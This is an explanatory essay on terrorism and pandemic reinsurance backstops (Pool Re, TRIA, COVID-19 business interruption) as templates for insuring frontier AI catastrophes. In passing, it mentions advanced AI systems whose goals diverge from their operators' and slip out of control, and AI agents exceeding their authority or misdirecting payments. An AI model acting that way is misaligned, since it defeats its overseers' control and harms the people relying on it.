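# Government reinsurance backstops for terrorism and pandemic risk as templates for frontier AI

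## How catastrophe insurance is layered and why governments joined it

A government reinsurance backstop is a state's standing commitment to pay part of the insured losses from a catastrophe, above whatever private insurers bear. Britain has had one for terrorism since 1993, through the mutual company Pool Re. The United States has had one since November 2002, when Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. COVID-19 prompted proposals for pandemic backstops. The newest candidate is frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Their misuse, failure or uncontrolled action might cause losses beyond what private insurers can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists government backstops among the institutions that may be needed to cover such losses.

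In both countries, private insurers covered terrorism before the government became involved. They stopped because reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, withdrew within months of a very large loss. The reinsurers withdrew in large part because of how the industry layers and prices large losses.

### One loss, three layers

An insurer collects a premium and promises to pay if a loss occurs. It usually passes on part of a large risk by buying reinsurance, and the reinsurer may in turn pass on part of what it has taken, which is called retrocession. *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer* (Collier, Keys and Mulder, 2026) explains that each of these contracts has an attachment point, below which the buyer still pays, and an exhaustion point, above which the seller owes nothing more. The band between the two points is called a layer, and the stack of layers is called a tower.

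Suppose an explosion wrecks part of a port and one insurer owes $900 million. The insurer pays the first $100 million itself, private reinsurance covers the next $400 million, and a government backstop covers losses between $500 million and $2 billion.

| Layer | Band of loss | Who pays | Payment on a $900 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | $0 to $100 million | The insurer | $100 million |
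| Reinsurance | $100 million to $500 million | Private reinsurers | $400 million |
| Backstop | $500 million to $2 billion | The government | $400 million |

The retention is the part of the loss that the insurer bears before anyone else pays. If the reinsurers had bought retrocession for half of their layer, other companies would pay $200 million of the reinsurers' $400 million. The port's owner deals with one insurer throughout. If the loss had been $90 million, neither of the upper layers would have paid anything. If it had been $2.5 billion, the insurer would have had to pay the last $500 million, or the port would have if the policy or the law capped what the insurer owed.

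Without the middle layer, the insurer's share of the loss from the same explosion rises from $100 million to $500 million, even with the government's promise in place. Without either, the insurer bears the full $900 million. An insurer in that position can find more capital, charge much more, or stop covering explosions.

### Why the average loss does not set the price

An insurer with 10,000 policyholders, each with a one in a hundred chance of losing $1 million in any year, would face average losses of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, as car crashes roughly are, even the worst year in a hundred would cost only about $123 million, and a small amount of capital (the owners' money, which pays claims when premiums run short) would cover the difference.

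If the same losses came instead from a single event that had a one in a hundred chance of happening each year and struck everyone at once, the average loss would still be $100 million a year. But the insurer would owe nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the event happened. Because it can't know which year that will be, it would need $10 billion available every year. If investors want an extra eight percent a year (an assumed rate) for putting their money at risk, the yearly premium would have to be about $830 million, with $100 million to cover the expected loss and about $730 million to pay for the use of capital.

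Losses that strike many policyholders at once from one cause are correlated losses, and Collier and colleagues write the price of reinsuring them as:

Premium = expected loss + cost of capital + uncertainty loads

The last term is a charge for uncertainty about the odds. An insurer that estimates the chance of a loss at one in a hundred, when the true chance is one in thirty, may become insolvent before it can correct the estimate.

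Real catastrophe losses are about this uneven. Collier and colleagues put Florida's insured hurricane losses at more than $17 billion in 2005, zero from 2006 to 2016, and $24 billion in 2017. Hurricane Andrew, in 1992, cost insurers seven times the premiums they earned in Florida that year and bankrupted eleven of them. In 1993, catastrophe reinsurance cost between five and seven times its average over the previous two decades. A big loss depletes the capital insurers need to back new policies, and it also shows them that they may have underestimated the risk. Both effects raise prices at the same time.

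A government has an advantage because it can borrow cheaply after a catastrophe instead of holding $10 billion in advance. Collier and colleagues base their case for a federal reinsurer of hurricane and wildfire losses on this difference, but they insist that the reinsurer should still charge for the expected loss. The saving is real, but any account of it must include the risk moved to taxpayers, who bear it without being asked what return they want.

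When reinsurers cannot estimate the odds at all, they may refuse to sell coverage rather than just change the price, even where no regulator limits what they charge. This happened in both of the cases that produced today's terrorism programs.

### London, 1992

On 10 April 1992 the Provisional IRA detonated a one-ton bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in the City of London. It killed three people and did £800 million of damage, according to StrategicRISK's *Terrorism pool boss Julian Enoizi on the future of the organisation*. The IRA had been bombing mainland Britain since the 1970s, but it had usually aimed at people. Mondaq's *Pool Re and Terrorism Risks in the UK* treats the Baltic Exchange bombing as the start of a new tactic of mass damage to property, which posed a very different risk to property insurers.

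Commercial reinsurers abandoned the market after the bomb, as The Independent reported, so property insurers faced the exposure alone and were likely to exclude terrorism from their policies. In December 1992 the government agreed to act as reinsurer of last resort. Insurers kept terrorism in their commercial property policies and passed the risk to Pool Re, a new mutual that they owned and the Treasury guaranteed. A second huge bomb, at Bishopsgate in 1993, cost Pool Re £140 million more than it had collected in premiums in its first year. It did not need the Treasury's money then, and Pool Re (2026) reports that it has never drawn on the guarantee.

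The harm to Britain if the market had stayed closed is hard to estimate, because the government acted within eight months of the bomb. According to Mondaq, exclusions might have forced some businesses out of London. Pool Re's chair writes that building cover in the major cities had become impossible to obtain, though Pool Re has an interest in showing that it was needed.

### The United States, 2001–02

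The American government took longer, and left a better record of what happens in between.

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies without pricing it separately. The attack on the World Trade Center cost them about $50 billion, of which reinsurers were to pay around two-thirds, according to testimony to Congress by its audit office, the GAO (Hillman 2002, *Terrorism Insurance*). Reinsurers were the first to stop covering terrorism. No regulator controlled the terms of their contracts, and most of those contracts came up for renewal around the start of 2002.

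Primary insurers, which sell to businesses, needed the states' permission to exclude terrorism. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the industry's standard policy wording, asked every state for it, and forty-five had agreed by 22 February 2002. Under the new wording, an insurer owed nothing once an attack caused more than $25 million of damage. Liability policies also excluded attacks that killed or seriously injured at least fifty people. Regulators agreed because they feared insolvencies. They estimated that a $25 million loss would threaten 886 insurers, about 44 percent of the companies in commercial lines. California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, which together made up more than 35 percent of the market, had not approved the wording. State laws also prevented insurers from excluding terrorism from workers' compensation almost everywhere, and from fire cover in about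 thirty states. Insurers therefore kept some of the terrorism risk that their reinsurers had stopped covering.

Property owners, and through them lenders, bore the rest. Hillman describes a New York contractor who could not borrow to build a thirty-story apartment block, a project that would have employed 500 workers, because no insurer would sell terrorism cover at any price. The owner of an East Coast office building had paid $60,000 for $80 million of insurance, terrorism included. After the attacks, the only quote the owner got was $800,000 for far less terrorism cover than the lender demanded. One buyer found enough cover, but it cost $6 million a year for a building whose entire insurance budget was $750,000, and the sale collapsed. Most of these firms spoke on condition of anonymity, and the GAO said it could not independently validate each account.

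The aggregate figures came from people who wanted a law:

- The Mortgage Bankers Association surveyed its members in June 2002. Twenty-five firms replied, and ALTA's *More Than $8 Billion In Commercial Property Deals Killed, Delayed Or Changed* (2002) puts the result at $3.7 billion of dead deals and $4.5 billion of delayed or repriced ones. The members had lent $73.8 billion the year before. The same announcement called for a federal backstop.
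- The Real Estate Roundtable counted more than 200 deals, worth $11.5 billion, that had stalled or slowed. ENR's *Terrorism Insurance Woes Hamper $11.5 Billion in Real Estate Deals* (2002) adds that 21 of the 28 respondents had in fact obtained terrorism insurance that year, although most of those policies had large gaps.
- President Bush, in remarks that the White House (2002) published, cited more than $15 billion of stalled transactions and 300,000 jobs on hold. An insurers' trade group, quoted by Insurance Journal (2002), gave a matching figure of $15.5 billion and attributed it to the real estate industry's own estimate.

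Many of these groups lobbied together. *Bush Asks Congress to Move on Terrorism Insurance* (2002) describes a 65-member Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, drawn from real estate, construction, retail, transport, entertainment and manufacturing. *Terrorism Coverage Hurting Lending Group Says* (2002) quotes a joint letter to the president from building unions and the large financial firms.

The best evidence from a source with no financial interest suggests otherwise. In April 2002, the Federal Reserve's *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey* (2002) asked 56 large domestic banks and 21 foreign ones about loans on landmark buildings, stadiums and large malls. Almost three-quarters of the domestic banks required terrorism insurance on fewer than a tenth of such loans. Of those that had received new applications since the attacks, 90 percent were rejecting them at about the same rate as before.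 Nonresidential construction fell by about a third in the last quarter of 2001, but the economy was already shrinking, and the Treasury's later review could not separate the effects of the downturn from those of the insurance shortage, according to Insurance Journal's *Bush Administration Policy Questions Need for Renewal of Federal Backstop* (2005). *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2022), a review for Congress, calls the evidence of wider harm "largely anecdotal".

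The GAO's cases and the Fed's survey can both be right. The stalled projects were mostly big buildings in big cities, and for most banks such properties backed less than 5 percent of commercial real estate lending. Some of the lost financing had also come from buyers of mortgage securities, whom the Fed did not survey. The lack of insurance probably did block deals for large city buildings. There is much weaker evidence that it was holding back the national economy, but that was the claim that persuaded Congress to act. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* records that lawmakers feared developers in high-risk areas would be unable to finance projects, at the expense of jobs and growth. Congress passed the Act in November 2002 as a three-year measure and had extended it four times by 2019.

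Hillman's testimony contains another argument for a backstop, which holds even if a lack of coverage doesn't stall construction. Insurers already have adjusters, records and a way of paying claims. If they leave the market before the next attack and the government decides to help the victims anyway, it has to build all of that from scratch during the disaster.

### What a frontier AI catastrophe might cost

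No insurer has paid for an AI catastrophe, so the loss estimates here are guesses about events that may never occur. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, and colleagues describe several ways one could happen. More than 80 percent of business deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could interrupt thousands of firms at once. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic withheld it from the public while operators of critical infrastructure patched their systems, but an attacker with a similar tool might hit power, payments and hospitals together. AI could also help terrorists make a biological weapon, and some experts warn that developers could lose control of advanced systems whose goals differ from those of the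 people running them.

Three sizes of direct loss are enough to test any design. The events paired with each size are illustrations, and nobody has a credible estimate of how likely any of the three is.

- **$10 billion.** A faulty model, or an attack through one, stops work at many companies for days. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers $15 billion.
- **$100 billion.** An AI-assisted attack disables infrastructure across a large country. This is about twice the insured loss from September 11.
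- **$1 trillion or more.** An engineered pandemic, for example. All the reinsurance capital in the world came to between $700 billion and $800 billion in late 2025, by the figures that Collier and colleagues cite, and that money also stands behind every hurricane and earthquake. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone.

Direct losses don't include the economic slump that may follow a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output in the worst case, partly because insurers would rush to exclude AI. This estimate warrants caution because it implies a total loss at least twenty times the direct damage, while the multiple for September 11 was less than three by their own figures. They put the deaths and property damage from that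 attack at $56 billion in today's money and the total, including lost output, at about $150 billion, and they attribute most of the extra loss to fear among consumers. The economy may turn out to depend more on AI than it did on office towers, but that still has to be shown.

Beyond trillion-dollar losses, insurance eventually becomes meaningless. Trout and colleagues note the warning that loss of control could, at the extreme, end in human extinction, which would leave no claimant, insurer or treasury. A premium for extinction would work as a tax, since nobody could ever collect on the policy. It might still be worth charging if it made developers more careful, and an insurer's safety conditions might lower the odds of the worst outcomes as well as lesser ones. But those are arguments about prevention and need to be judged separately from the case for compensation. A backstop that made dangerous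 development cheaper would increase the risk of extinction, even if it helped cover smaller losses.

### The decisions in order

A government that wants a backstop for frontier AI has to settle these questions, and the early answers constrain the later ones:

1. Can private insurers carry the loss without the state?
2. Does the scheme cover victims' own policies or the liability of AI developers?
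3. What kind of event opens it, and who certifies that such an event has happened?
4. How do insurers and the state split the loss?
5. Does the state recover its money afterwards, and from whom?
6. Should it collect money before any event, through a fund, a fee or catastrophe bonds?
7. What brings insurers and businesses into the scheme?
8. What happens when the loss strikes everywhere at once, as in a pandemic?
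9. When does the program expire, and how does the state's share shrink?
10. Is the backstop displacing reinsurance that private firms would have sold?
11. How do countries share a loss that crosses their borders?

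## Test whether private insurers can carry the loss

Private insurers cover factory fires, plane crashes and most storms without a government backstop. A state that offers them one for AI needs evidence that they are unable, not just unwilling, to carry the loss.

### The conditions of insurability

Insurers often test a new risk against nine criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Schanz, Eling and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk*, apply all nine to COVID-19. For a decision about a backstop, they come down to five conditions:

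1. The insurer has many policyholders, and their losses don't arrive together.
2. Both sides can tell which losses the policy covers and what each one cost.
3. The insurer can estimate how often losses will occur.
4. Customers can afford a premium that covers claims, expenses and the cost of capital.
5. The insurer has enough capital to survive the largest loss that one event could cause.

Under Berliner's scheme, a risk that fails any one criterion is uninsurable for that company. But Schanz and colleagues accept that a risk is insurable whenever a buyer and an insurer agree on terms, and that better data can make new risks insurable. A market can also be missing because too few customers want the cover. Before 2020, businesses could buy PathogenRX, a policy against interruption by an epidemic, but few did.

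### Pandemic losses against insurers' capital

When governments closed businesses in the spring of 2020 to slow COVID-19, owners looked to their business interruption insurance, which replaces income lost while a firm can't operate. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021) counts eleven states, plus Puerto Rico, where legislators introduced bills to make insurers pay for some or all of these losses.

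The insurers' trade group, APCIA, told a New York hearing that insurers cannot protect against downturns that hit a whole nation at once. It estimated that pandemic closures were costing American firms with fewer than 100 employees $255 billion to $431 billion a month, while all US home, car and business insurers together had a surplus (assets beyond what they owed) of about $800 billion. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Property Casualty Trade Group Updates Business Interruption Analysis*, the group estimated losses of $393 billion to $668 billion a month for firms with fewer than 500 employees, against $4.5 billion of monthly premiums in the relevant lines of insurance.

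Others tried to work out how much of the loss would reach insurers. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, estimated what insurers would owe if a law voided the exclusions in their policies. The Committee reduced the trade group's figure because only 30 to 40 percent of small firms carry the cover. Lawrence Powell, an insurance professor at the University of Alabama, assumed that half of them do and calculated an upper limit, which Scott and Barlyn (2020) reported for Reuters in *U.S. insurers use lofty estimates to beat back coronavirus claims*.

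| Source of the estimate | What it counts (firms under 100 employees unless noted) | Loss per month | Surplus | Months until the surplus is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' trade group | All closure losses | $255–431 billion | $800 billion | 2 to 3 |
| AM Best | Insured losses if exclusions were void | $150–200 billion | $633 billion (insurers exposed to these claims) | 3 to 4 |
| Committee on Capital Markets Regulation | Losses of small firms that carry the cover | $76.5–172.4 billion | $800 billion | 5 to 10 |
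| Powell | Ceiling if half of small firms carry the cover | $120 billion | $800 billion | 7 |

The last column divides surplus by monthly loss. Tax relief would raise the result slightly. AM Best calculated that a two-month closure would consume 37 to 50 percent of the exposed surplus after tax.

The trade group's numbers deserve suspicion. Scott and Barlyn describe them as a worst case that the industry used successfully to lobby against the state and city bills. The estimate assumed that the virus would affect 60 to 90 percent of small businesses, and the industry presented it as a cost that insurers might have to pay, although most small firms had no such cover. It also came from the first weeks of the pandemic, when losses were probably at their highest. Tyler Leverty of the University of Wisconsin told Reuters that the cost would be "in the millions per month" for policies without a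 pandemic exclusion. By November 2020 insurers had paid $420 million and closed 84 percent of some 210,000 claims without payment, according to state regulators' data cited by the Committee.

But Leverty's figure measures only what insurers owed under the contracts they had sold. A government that wants pandemic cover to exist needs to know what they would owe if they had sold it widely. Even at the lowest estimate in the table, those losses would exhaust insurers' surplus in under a year, and the same surplus also has to cover claims for homes, cars and injured workers. The trade group exaggerated, but its conclusion that private insurers could not carry the loss still holds.

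Global figures support the same conclusion. Schanz and colleagues compare the World Bank's estimate of $4.5 trillion in lost output for 2020 with McKinsey's figure of $1.6 trillion for the yearly premiums of all property and casualty insurers, whose capital they estimate at $1.6 trillion as well. Business interruption premiums came to only about $30 billion a year, so insurers would have needed 150 years of them to cover the lost output. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, published the study, and Schanz and colleagues concede that lost output is an imperfect measure of what businesses lost, partly because governments supported many firms. These doubts don't change the conclusion, because claims for even a third of the lost output would have taken nearly all of the industry's capital.

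The premium is too high for the same reason. Suppose closures cost insurers Powell's estimate of $120 billion a month for three months, a total of $360 billion. Industry experts cited by Schanz and colleagues expect a major pandemic every 30 to 40 years, so the average loss would be $9 billion to $12 billion a year. American businesses pay about $72 billion a year for commercial property insurance, so they might be able to afford that. But insurers would also need the full $360 billion available every year. Premiums would supply some of it, and investors would have to provide the other $325 billion or so. If investors again want an extra eight percent a year, that would add about $26 billion and raise the total premium to between $35 billion and $38 billion, about half of what businesses now pay for all their property insurance.

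### Why pooling failed

A reinsurer can cover hurricanes in Florida because it also covers earthquakes in Japan, and the two rarely happen together. In March 2020, the pandemic closed restaurants in Milan and gyms in Ohio within days of each other, leaving no unaffected region or trade whose premiums could pay for the others' losses. Financial markets also fell, so insurers' investments lost value just when claims would have peaked.

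The odds were harder to estimate because most of the business loss came from governments' decisions about what to close and for how long, and insurers had no record of such decisions to learn from. Schanz and colleagues also identify a moral hazard, since a government has less reason to reopen quickly if it can make insurers pay for the losses. Insurers would face the same difficulty if a regulator ordered a widely used AI model offline.

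Yet the same pandemic was insurable in other lines. Life insurers had long records of excess deaths, and they save on annuities when more people die. The limited number of hospital beds caps health insurers' costs, and patients put off other treatment. Schanz and colleagues conclude that both could carry a pandemic like COVID-19. Insurability depends on the kind of loss as well as the event, so whether "AI risk" is insurable is too broad a question.

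### What the policies covered

Policyholders and insurers also disagreed about what their policies covered. American policies typically required physical damage to the insured property, and in recent years they had excluded contagious disease, according to *Improving the Availability and Affordability of Pandemic Risk Insurance* (Dixon and Morikawa, 2021), a study that the insurers' trade group partly funded. Owners sued anyway. Some argued that losing the use of a restaurant is a physical loss, and a North Carolina court agreed. Insurers did well where the policy excluded viruses by name, but less well where they relied on an exclusion for "fungus" and "pollutants". Courts had decided only some of the roughly 1,500 cases filed by early 2021, but insurers had won dismissal in 90 percent of those decided in federal court and 51 percent of those decided in state court, according to the Committee.

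British policyholders did better. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how insurers treat customers, brought a test case against eight insurers over a sample of standard policy wordings. Some covered business interruption caused by a notifiable disease within a set distance of the premises, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that the national lockdown would have closed businesses even if nobody nearby had fallen ill, so local cases had caused no loss. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in January 2021 in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance*. It held that every COVID-19 case in the country when the government ordered the lockdown was an equal cause of that order, so a single case inside the radius was enough to establish causation.

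Insurers who thought they had covered a local outbreak had in fact covered a pandemic, while collecting premiums only for the smaller risk. Many insurers may now be in the same position with AI.

### The state of AI insurance in late 2026

According to the broker Aon, more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that it sits in ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude losses from AI. The figure appears in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Trout and colleagues describe this exposure as unpriced, and say that many insurers don't know how large it is because they haven't asked. They cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five claimed to have a mature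 system for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers have begun preparing to exclude AI losses before a catastrophe occurs. The Insurance Services Office, which drafted the terrorism exclusions after September 11, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026, and its parent company is considering more for AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. A filing allows an insurer to use the wording but is little evidence of how many policies contain it. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically.

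Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. Its chief executive said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, the head of its brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that Marsh would advise clients to seek coverage elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Another Marsh specialist argues that AI only causes familiar kinds of harm in a new way (Digi24, *Avertismentul Anthropic*). Martin Eling, a co-author of the pandemic study, partly disagrees. He thinks operational errors with clear causes and limited losses look insurable, but a single failure that hits many organizations at once does not (Homeland Security Newswire, *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*).

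The two positions are compatible. Insurers are familiar with wrong invoices and injured workers, but thousands of either on one day from one defective model would be new, and three providers already supply the models for most business deployments. Trout and colleagues want insurers to sell much more AI cover, but advise them to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. Those failures are the AI loss that most resembles the pandemic closures of 2020.

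Private insurers offer explicit AI cover, but only in small amounts. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. According to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering self-insurance. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy for smaller American firms that the insurer Cowbell plans to sell from January 2027. It would cover incidents in which AI agents exceed their authority, expose data or misdirect payments. Some of the new policies have large gaps. According to Bloomberg Law, one kind covers only a named model used for its declared purpose, and another excludes systems that the customer can't explain.

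Much of the testimony about a shortage of cover comes from people who sell into that market. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, says that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Studer also sees too little capacity but says this is changing.

Anthropic is a buyer, and its evidence has a different weakness. It filed for a share offering on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident. The warning shows that a very large potential customer doesn't count on finding enough cover. But companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose every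 risk they can think of, and the warning contains no estimate of the loss or of insurers' capacity, so it can't establish how much the industry could cover.

No one can yet estimate the odds of a loss well, either. Eling found that reported AI incidents and lawsuits had grown by 30 to 62 percent a year, depending on the database, but cautioned that some of the rise comes from wider use of AI and better reporting. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so that last year's claims involve a different product from the one being insured now.

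### Three loss sizes

**A $10 billion loss** would equal little more than one percent of the surplus American insurers held in 2020, so they have the money to cover it. Trout and colleagues think private markets could, under strain, bear losses in the low tens of billions. That estimate may be too low, since the lead author's company would gain if the state took the losses above the company's own layer. Insurers lack clear policy wording, usable data and a price for the risk, and a government could help with all three without promising to pay claims. Private cover could fall short if the whole loss fell on one developer, whose insurance might be limited to a few hundred million dollars. Anthropic could pay the rest itself, since it has about $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but a small developer would go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid.

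The industry could probably pay for a **$100 billion loss** once. That is about an eighth of American insurers' 2020 surplus, and a similar share of the world's reinsurance capital in late 2025. But insurers also paid for September 11, which cost half as much, and then stopped selling terrorism cover. Some companies would fail if their customers all depended on the same AI model, and nobody can tell which companies those are while policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses. Other losses would fall into gaps between policies. For example, cyber insurance usually excludes the bodily injury and physical damage that an attack on a power grid would cause. The case for a backstop is strongest at this size of loss, mainly because a backstop would keep insurers in the market before and after the event, and less because they lack the money.

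**At $1 trillion**, the loss is too large for private capital because it exceeds the 2020 surplus of American insurers and all the reinsurance capital in the world. An engineered pandemic would probably bring closures again, and private insurers could bear only a thin first layer of the losses and handle claims for the state. Life and health insurers might not cope either, since Schanz and colleagues warn that a pathogen more lethal than COVID-19 could test them.

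### Too early or too late

A government that moves too early pays for losses that private insurers were about to cover. Trout and colleagues believe that companies could each buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers pool incident data and agree on standards. The backstop probably came too soon if coverage limits were rising and new insurers were entering the market when it opened, but limits then stalled just below the point where the state starts to pay. It would also be a bad sign if the scheme mainly benefited developers with enough cash to bear the loss themselves.

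Weak sales alone would be poor evidence of whether private insurers can carry the loss. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90 percent of business leaders said they needed insurance for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. But as with PathogenRX, companies may not buy cover they later wish they had. Refusals are better evidence, if customers sought a specific amount of cover and no insurer would quote at any price.

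The market's retreat after September 11 suggests three signs that a backstop is overdue: reinsurance contracts exclude AI, a rising share of renewed policies carry the optional exclusions, and lenders or customers demand AI cover that firms can't find. Governments have fewer choices after a catastrophe. In the US, for example, the Constitution limits laws that rewrite existing contracts, which is one reason the 2020 bills to impose pandemic cover failed.

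Regulators could collect most of this evidence now. Trout and colleagues want insurers to report the number of AI policies they have sold, the premiums and the claims. A government deciding on a backstop would also need data on refusals, the exclusions in force and the terms of reinsurance contracts.

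## Choose whose losses are covered: victims' policies or developers' liability

A government that doubts private insurers can cover the losses from an AI catastrophe has to decide whether to help the victims' insurers or the developer's. Victims would claim on their first-party policies, which pay for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burned warehouse or a month without sales. The developer would need liability cover, which pays what the policyholder owes to others, for the lawsuits against it.

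The terrorism programs mainly back the victims' own insurers. Pool Re reinsures commercial property policies, so the owner of a bombed office claims on their own insurance and doesn't have to sue anyone. The American program is broader.

### What the American program reinsures

The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts American insurers' 2025 premiums in the lines that the program covers at $289.7 billion. Those premiums pay for every risk in the policies, of which terrorism is a small part.

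| Type of policy | 2025 premiums | Share | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial property, including fire, marine and machinery | $109.6 billion | 38% | The business's own damage and lost income |
| Liability, including product liability | $104.9 billion | 36% | What the business owes to others |
| Workers' compensation | $72.4 billion | 25% | Injured employees, whoever was at fault |
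| Aircraft | $2.8 billion | 1% | Damage and liability |

Commercial cyber policies count if the insurer writes them in one of these lines. Workers' compensation is the most open-ended line, because state law requires insurers to cover terrorism under it with no dollar limit.

Liability makes up more than a third of the premiums, but Webel puts it at 23 percent of the insured losses from September 11, behind business interruption at 34 percent and property at 30 percent. Liability policies pay when, for example, tenants sue a landlord over poor security. They might also pay claims against an AI developer. If the Treasury Secretary certified an AI-assisted attack as terrorism, the developer's general liability policy would probably fall within the program, but its professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in a firm's services, would not. The United States may therefore already have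 a partial, unintended backstop for AI developers.

The program leaves out most of what households would claim for. It covers only commercial insurance, not homes or private cars. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the text of the law as amended, also excludes life and health insurance, medical malpractice, commercial vehicles, crops and several financial lines. Group life insurance was nearly included, since an employer's whole staff may die in one building. Congress told the Treasury to study it and to extend the program to it if insurers and customers could not reasonably obtain cover. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes a Senate bill that would have required the program to include it, but the law still excludes it.

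### Rules for lawsuits after an attack

The Act also changes how victims can sue. Once the Secretary certifies an attack, a single federal claim replaces all state-law claims for property damage, injury and death. Courts still apply the substantive law of the state where the attack happened. A judicial panel has 90 days to choose the federal court or courts that will hear every case. These rules don't protect people who knowingly took part in the attack or helped with it.

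Where state law allows, victims can still win punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the victim's loss. These damages don't count as insured losses, so the Treasury pays no share of them. The House had considered a bill that would have eliminated them. A FindLaw commentary objected that the bill benefited only insurers and their clients, whereas the airline rescue law of 2001 had cut victims' damages but given them a compensation fund in exchange. The rule Congress adopted is the better one to copy for AI, because a developer that recklessly released a dangerous model could still face punitive damages and taxpayers would pay none of them.

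An insurer that knows the government will pay most of a settlement has less reason to bargain. Under U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) regulations, an insurer needs advance approval to settle a liability claim for $2 million or more per claimant for injury or death, or $10 million or more for property damage. If the Treasury doesn't answer a complete request within 30 days, the settlement counts as approved. An insurer that settles without permission normally loses the federal share of that payment. A scheme that reinsured AI developers would depend heavily on this approval rule, because almost all its payments would be for settlements or judgments.

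Developers looking for protection may prefer a different American law, the SAFETY Act of 2002. It sends suits against sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology to federal court and bans punitive damages, according to the text on Counsel Stack. But it protects products deployed to stop an attack or recover from one, so a company selling defensive AI tools could perhaps use it, but the maker of the model that the attacker used could not.

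### One attack, two routes to payment

Suppose a criminal uses an AI system to break into a hospital chain's computers and shut them down for three weeks. The chain loses $600 million in income and repair costs. Its hospitals divert ambulances and postpone operations, so some patients die and others suffer lasting injuries. A court would value their claims at $300 million. Independent clinics that rely on the chain's records have $100 million in uninsured losses. The chain has $400 million of cyber insurance with no AI exclusion. The developer is a small company with $300 million of liability insurance and few other assets.

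If the hospitals claim on their own policies, their insurers need evidence that a covered kind of attack stopped the computers and that the hospitals lost income. The insurers don't need to know which AI system the criminal used or whether its developer was careless, so they can advance money within weeks and argue about fault later. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss (subrogation).

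If the victims instead sue the developer, they have to identify the model, show that its safeguards fell short of reasonable care, and show that the attack would have failed without the model. The developer will answer that the criminal caused the harm, that another company's model could have done the same, and that the hospitals had left known flaws unpatched. Courts also often reject negligence claims for lost income alone, so the hospitals and clinics might lose even if the developer was careless.

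The table assumes that the claimants win everything in court and divide the developer's insurance in proportion to their losses.

| | Hospitals' insurers pay | Developer's insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | Weeks or months | Years, unless the developer settles |
| What the claimant must prove | A covered attack and the size of the loss | The model's role, the developer's fault and the size of the loss |
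| Hospitals ($600 million) | $400 million | $180 million |
| Deaths and injuries ($300 million) | Nothing | $90 million |
| Uninsured clinics ($100 million) | Nothing | $30 million |
| Who bears the cost | Insurers and, through later premiums, their other customers; victims bear $600 million | The developer's insurer; victims bear $700 million |

A backstop for the hospitals' insurers would encourage them to sell larger policies, and the money would arrive while the hospitals still needed it to stay open. The backstop wouldn't help the clinics. It also wouldn't help the families, because cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury. Even if the attack counted as terrorism, the existing American program wouldn't reinsure the patients' life and health insurers or the hospitals' malpractice insurers.

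A backstop behind the developer's insurer could raise every victim's payment from 30 cents on the dollar to the full amount, even for those who never bought a policy. But victims would wait years for the money, and taxpayers would be paying off a private company's debt.

The two routes can also conflict. If insurers pay the hospitals $400 million and then sue the developer, they compete with the families for the same $300 million. A family that has lost its main earner often can't wait as long for the money as an insurer can. Any scheme that encourages insurers or the state to recover money from developers needs a rule that pays uncompensated victims first.

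### Who controls the risk

Building owners can hire guards and install barriers, but they don't create the terrorist threat, whereas frontier AI developers decide what to train, how thoroughly to test it, who may use it, and whether to release it. According to research cited in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Users become less able to prevent it as models act more independently and as developers come to know more than their customers about how the models behave.

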